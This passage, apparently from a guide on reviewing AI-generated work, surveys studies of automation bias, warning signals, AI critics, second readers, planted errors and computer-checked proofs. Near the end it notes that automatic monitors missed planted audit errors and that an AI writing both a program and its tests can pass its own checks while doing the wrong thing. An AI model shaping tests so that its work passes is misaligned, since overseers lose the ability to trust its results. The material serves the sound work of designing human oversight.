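Some skills are not worth preserving. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand, but most programmers now let the programming language do it. One Anthropic engineer admitted to losing software skills but said those skills could come back if needed: "I just don't need them anymore!" Another thought that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will go back to how it was before AI, and did not expect that to happen.

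The case for letting a skill go is strong when a tool is so dependable that nobody needs to inspect its work. Programmers rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, because a compiler follows fixed rules. A language model is less predictable, so someone still has to judge the result. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people should let go of obsolete skills, but that losing expertise is a problem when they remain accountable for work they no longer understand. A professional who signs an AI draft remains accountable for it, and so needs the expertise to judge it.

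Reviewers and supervisors can afford to lose different things:

| Skill | Reviewer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting quickly, remembering exact commands or formats | Can mostly lapse | Can mostly lapse |
| Reading contracts, accounts or code | Needed to compare the draft with its source | Needed to check samples |
| Estimating the answer beforehand | Needed to notice a plausible error | Needed to notice a run going wrong |
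| Finding the cause of an error | Useful, but the reviewer can send the work back | Needed to correct the process |
| Breaking a job into parts | Rarely needed | Needed to instruct the AI system and place control points |

Better tools may change some of what reviewers need to do. Jenniferplusplus argues that AI systems produce so much code that only thorough automatic testing can catch the faults, which would make reading every line less important. Someone would still have to understand the system well enough to decide what to test.

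Letting one skill lapse may also weaken another. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search can easily fix syntax mistakes. The engineers who had written their code without AI still did better on the questions about reading and debugging code. Writing code may therefore be worth practising even for someone who only checks it. It is probably not the only way to learn, though, since the five engineers who had the assistant write code and explain it did at least as well on the quiz.

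## Measures that help people catch errors

Even skilled reviewers miss errors, so organisations add warning signals, second readers and automatic tests. A reviewer working alone can use some of these measures, but most work better if a supervisor builds them into the process.

| Measure | What the reviewer can do | What the supervisor has to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signals | Look harder at doubtful answers | Build the signal and measure how often it is wrong |
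| Answering first | Write down an answer before opening the draft | Hide the AI's answer until then |
| Links to sources | Open them | Instruct the AI system to supply them |
| AI critic | Ask a second model to look for errors | Choose the critic and give it the sources |
| Second human reader | Ask a colleague | Keep the two readers independent and pay for their time |
| Planted errors | Nothing, since a reviewer who knew about each one could not be tested | Plant them, count the catches and remove them afterwards |
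| Computer checks | Confirm that the computer checked the right thing | Require work in a form that a computer can check |

### Warning signals

A warning signal marks the answers most likely to be wrong, so a reviewer knows where to spend time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 72 physicians. As in the same team's 2025 trial, the physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult an AI system's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, which came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

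According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour of the light. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models were fully confident. One of the three was GPT-5.1 itself, so only two ratings came from other models.

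Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be small. If the whole gain came from the three misleading cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points each. Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the 2025 trial, so the signals may have recovered about half of a loss that size, although the trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The same group saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects.

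Software produces the ratings at little cost. False alarms are a bigger problem, especially when errors are rare. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half the answers are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a real error. If 2% are wrong, only 14% do, and a reviewer may soon stop taking red lights seriously.

A green light on a wrong answer could do more damage. If all three models receive a contract without its amendment, they may all assign high confidence to the wrong end date, and a reviewer who would have opened the file may decide not to. The trial may also overstate how well GPT-5.1 rates answers, because the researchers had introduced the errors it was rating. In ordinary use, it would have to flag its own errors. Before letting reviewers skip green answers, a supervisor should have someone check a sample of them from scratch.

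### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A lawyer who writes down a 40% chance of winning before opening the AI's memo can compare that independent estimate with the memo's 70%. Researchers call this kind of measure cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can accept an answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, an influential early test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

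| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs, combined | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

The forcing designs helped, but people who used them still did much worse than people who never saw the wrong suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Across all questions, including those where the suggestion was right, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing designs and 56% without them. People with forcing designs also found the system more complex to use.

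Later results are mixed. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians do better seeing the AI's analysis first or answering first, using 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

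The researchers had not planted errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. Seeing good advice early helps, so a trial in which most of the advice is good will tend to favour showing it first. Answering before seeing the advice should matter more when the AI is wrong, but this trial provides little evidence about that.

It also revealed a risk that the reviewer's opinion will influence the AI's. Physicians who answered before consulting the AI system pasted their answers into it along with the case. The system was told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that they influenced its analysis anyway. A reviewer who wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold their own until the AI has answered.

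Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

A supervisor might use a similar idea at a control point by asking questions about the AI's plan before the work goes ahead. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error in the plan. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth had no questions to answer.

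According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered them accepted fewer faulty plans than people who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, they were less likely to give accurate feedback than the group without questions. The experiment therefore weakly supports adding such questions to a control point.

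Requiring people to stop and approve an AI's work may not change their attitudes much either. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people after they had used a literature review tool that requires human approval at three points for about 15 minutes. About 35% still reported high trust in its summaries without additional human checking. The survey did not record who skipped a check, but people with that much trust could easily approve the output without reviewing it.

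### Explanations and links to sources

An explanation can expose the faulty reasoning behind a wrong answer, but a plausible explanation often makes a wrong answer more convincing. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer.

An explanation can help people catch errors if it lets them check the answer. For example, if an AI system's answer is only that a maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the answer includes the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. But many explanations list the factors that influenced an answer, which can help someone understand the system without showing whether this particular answer is right.

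Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

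Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors in five maze experiments with 731 people. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers on harder mazes, because following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but not on easy ones. Explanations that were easier to check helped more, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

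The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain. A three-page explanation of a two-page contract summary would take too much effort to be worthwhile. A link that opens the contract at the relevant line is better because the reviewer can compare it with the summary in seconds.

A valid path proves that the maze has a way out, but a link to clause 14 doesn't prove that the contract's end date is correct. If an amendment changed the date, the link would only make the wrong date look verified. The AI system should therefore also state where it searched for amendments.

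Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of sources and explanations separately. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions after seeing a response from a fictional language model that was right half the time.

| What came with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
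|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People were most likely to avoid a wrong answer when they were given sources alone, but when the AI was right, they did worse than with an explanation and sources. At these rates, sources alone give better results overall only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate system, an organisation would choose sources alone only if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

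People also have to open the sources, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more often.

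Contradictions also helped people catch errors. When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 30.3% of participants gave the right answer, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. A tool that removes contradictions without fixing their cause would take away one of the few clues an outsider can use.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for errors in another model's work. In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a critic trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

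Researchers have since tested critics on whole documents. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some statements and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used.

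Running GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper, but someone then has to read its comments. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, an average of about 51 per paper, and only about seven per paper matched planted errors. At two minutes per comment, sorting them would take more than an hour and a half per paper. Many of the other comments may have been right, because the original papers also had faults, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

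Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure them. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also ran the critics on unaltered copies. Results depended heavily on the model and its instructions, as the detection rates for astrophysics show:

| Model | One-sentence request for a review | Detailed instructions |
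|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The three strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the errors that the researchers had designed to be subtle. Physicians in Biro's experiment caught 35%, though the documents and errors were very different.

Critics also need supervision, because they may not check sources even when they can. Claude Code could download the papers that an author cited but never did. Skepthical, which had to read every cited paper, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seemed better, requiring the reading gave no advantage. A supervisor who wants a critic to consult the sources should therefore require it and check the record of which ones it opened.

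For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly false. Because this is a share of comments, it doesn't measure how much correct work a critic would mark as wrong. Comments on mathematics were much less reliable. Among those from the leading models, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The researchers built Skepthical and used its own mathematics module to judge the comments on mathematics, which could bias the results in its favour. AI models also made most of the other judgements about what counted as a catch or a false alarm, and people checked those judgements for only one paper. The results are good evidence that critics can find many planted errors, but weaker evidence about false alarms.

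In medicine, *One note in three* (2026) cites a supplier's test in which clinicians without help flagged errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the supplier's automated reviewer flagged them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed most of the faulty notes. But the supplier benefits from that conclusion, and false alarms could explain part of the gap.

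The way a reviewer uses the critic also affects how many errors are caught. If a critic catches 70% of errors and a reviewer who reads the draft independently catches 35%, together they catch about 80%, provided their misses are unrelated. A reviewer who reads only the passages the critic marks can catch 70% at most. Reading the draft before the critic's comments avoids this limit but gives up much of the time the critic might have saved.

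### A second human reader

If two readers each catch 35% of errors and their misses are independent, an error gets past both 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), so together they catch 58%. If 8% of drafts contain an error, adding the second reader would reduce the share of drafts with an uncaught error from 5.2% to 3.4%, but double the checking time.

A second reader adds less if both readers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of catching an easy error and a 10% chance of catching a hard one, and half the errors are of each kind. Each reader catches 35% of the errors on average, and together they catch 51.5%. The second reader adds nothing for errors that neither reader has the knowledge to catch. Two readers with different knowledge, such as a lawyer and an accountant, may therefore catch more errors than two lawyers.

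Second readers also lose their independence easily. In 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues reported on 5,140 doses of medicine that nurses gave in a children's hospital. The rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of them. For more than 90% of those 3,563 doses, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the result of a calculation. Only about 1% received a fully independent second check. Among the doses that required two checks, those that got them were not significantly less likely to involve an error than those that did not.

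This study was observational, so it can't prove that the second check had no effect. It also included too few independent checks to judge their value. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. Nurses may have taken these checks more seriously because they had chosen to do them, or those doses may have differed in other ways.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose having a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. A second person is consulted only if they disagree, and makes the decision without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this method with over 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and of growths in the bowel.

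Overall, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

When the AI was right and a person's own answer was wrong, people who saw the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people who saw its advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases. People and the AI often found the same cases hard.

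If those gains and losses stayed the same, the method would improve accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. It suits an organisation that wants as many correct answers as possible, but one that mainly fears AI errors should be more cautious, because nobody rechecks a case when the first person and the AI make the same mistake. The method also works better for fixed choices, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", than for a ten-page memo, because two authors will always differ on something.

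### Planted test errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and shows screeners whether they spotted them. Screeners therefore see targets more often and get feedback that their ordinary work seldom provides.

Laboratory work suggests why it might help. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people kept missing rare targets despite several attempts to change how they searched. But short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped them miss fewer when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Like the earlier experiments on rare targets, though, this one used pictures.

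In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests something similar for AI output. A company would occasionally plant errors in it, record whether reviewers caught them and share anonymized results with the team. The article reports no test of the proposal. In experiments such as Biro's, researchers planted errors in AI drafts to measure what people miss, but did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert.

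Even if planting errors doesn't make reviewers more attentive, it measures the share of errors they catch, which ordinary review cannot do. In the earlier example, the reviewer found three errors in 1,000 outputs from the better model. If the reviewer also caught 15% of planted errors, the supervisor could estimate that those outputs contained about 20 errors (3 / 0.15).

The estimate depends on planting enough errors of the right kind. If a reviewer catches 14 of 40 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 35%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 51%. If the planted errors are misspelled names and the real ones are missed amendments, the estimate will be far too high. Litvak had to redesign the first set of planted errors because the AI critics found them too easily.

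Planting errors in live work is also dangerous because some may never be removed. The supervisor should keep a list of them and restore the correct text before anyone relies on the document, or use copies of old work instead. Supervisors can test automatic monitoring in the same way. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 artificial sets of audit documents, each containing one kind of planted error. The monitoring results were statistically indistinguishable from those for 20 sets without planted errors. A company that had not planted the errors could have concluded from those results that nothing was wrong.

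### Work that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a stronger check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45% came with code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

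A program can check a proof if its author writes the theorem and every step in a formal language such as Lean. The program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, so fatigue and writing style don't affect the check. For example, it rejects a proof if a plus sign should be a minus and the step no longer follows as a result.

The program can't check whether the author stated the right theorem. If the sign error is in the theorem itself, the program may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Definitions can cause the same problem. In Lean, subtracting five from three gives zero if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because the natural numbers don't include negatives. A theorem about differences could therefore be true in Lean but mean something other than what the paper claims.

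A human still has to compare the formal theorem and its definitions with the claim in the paper, and check that the proof doesn't rest on an unproved assumption. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, since a theorem may take a few lines while its proof takes thousands. But it requires someone who knows the subject, because a wrong definition can be hard to notice. The human also has to decide whether the result is interesting, which the proof-checking program doesn't assess.

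Few parts of professional work are as exact as a proof, but a program can check those that are. It can add up the losses in a legal memo, run tests on software or confirm that a notice deadline falls six months before a contract ends. For the supply contract, the program would start from the wrong date. It would confirm that a deadline of 30 June 2028 fits an end date of 31 December 2028, even though both are a year too late.

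Software tests have the same limit when an AI system writes both the program and the tests. If the system misunderstands what the client wants, the program can do the wrong thing and still pass the tests. A supervisor can guard against this by having someone who knows the client's needs write or approve the tests before the work starts. The reviewer can then leave most routine checking to the tests and concentrate on what they don't cover.
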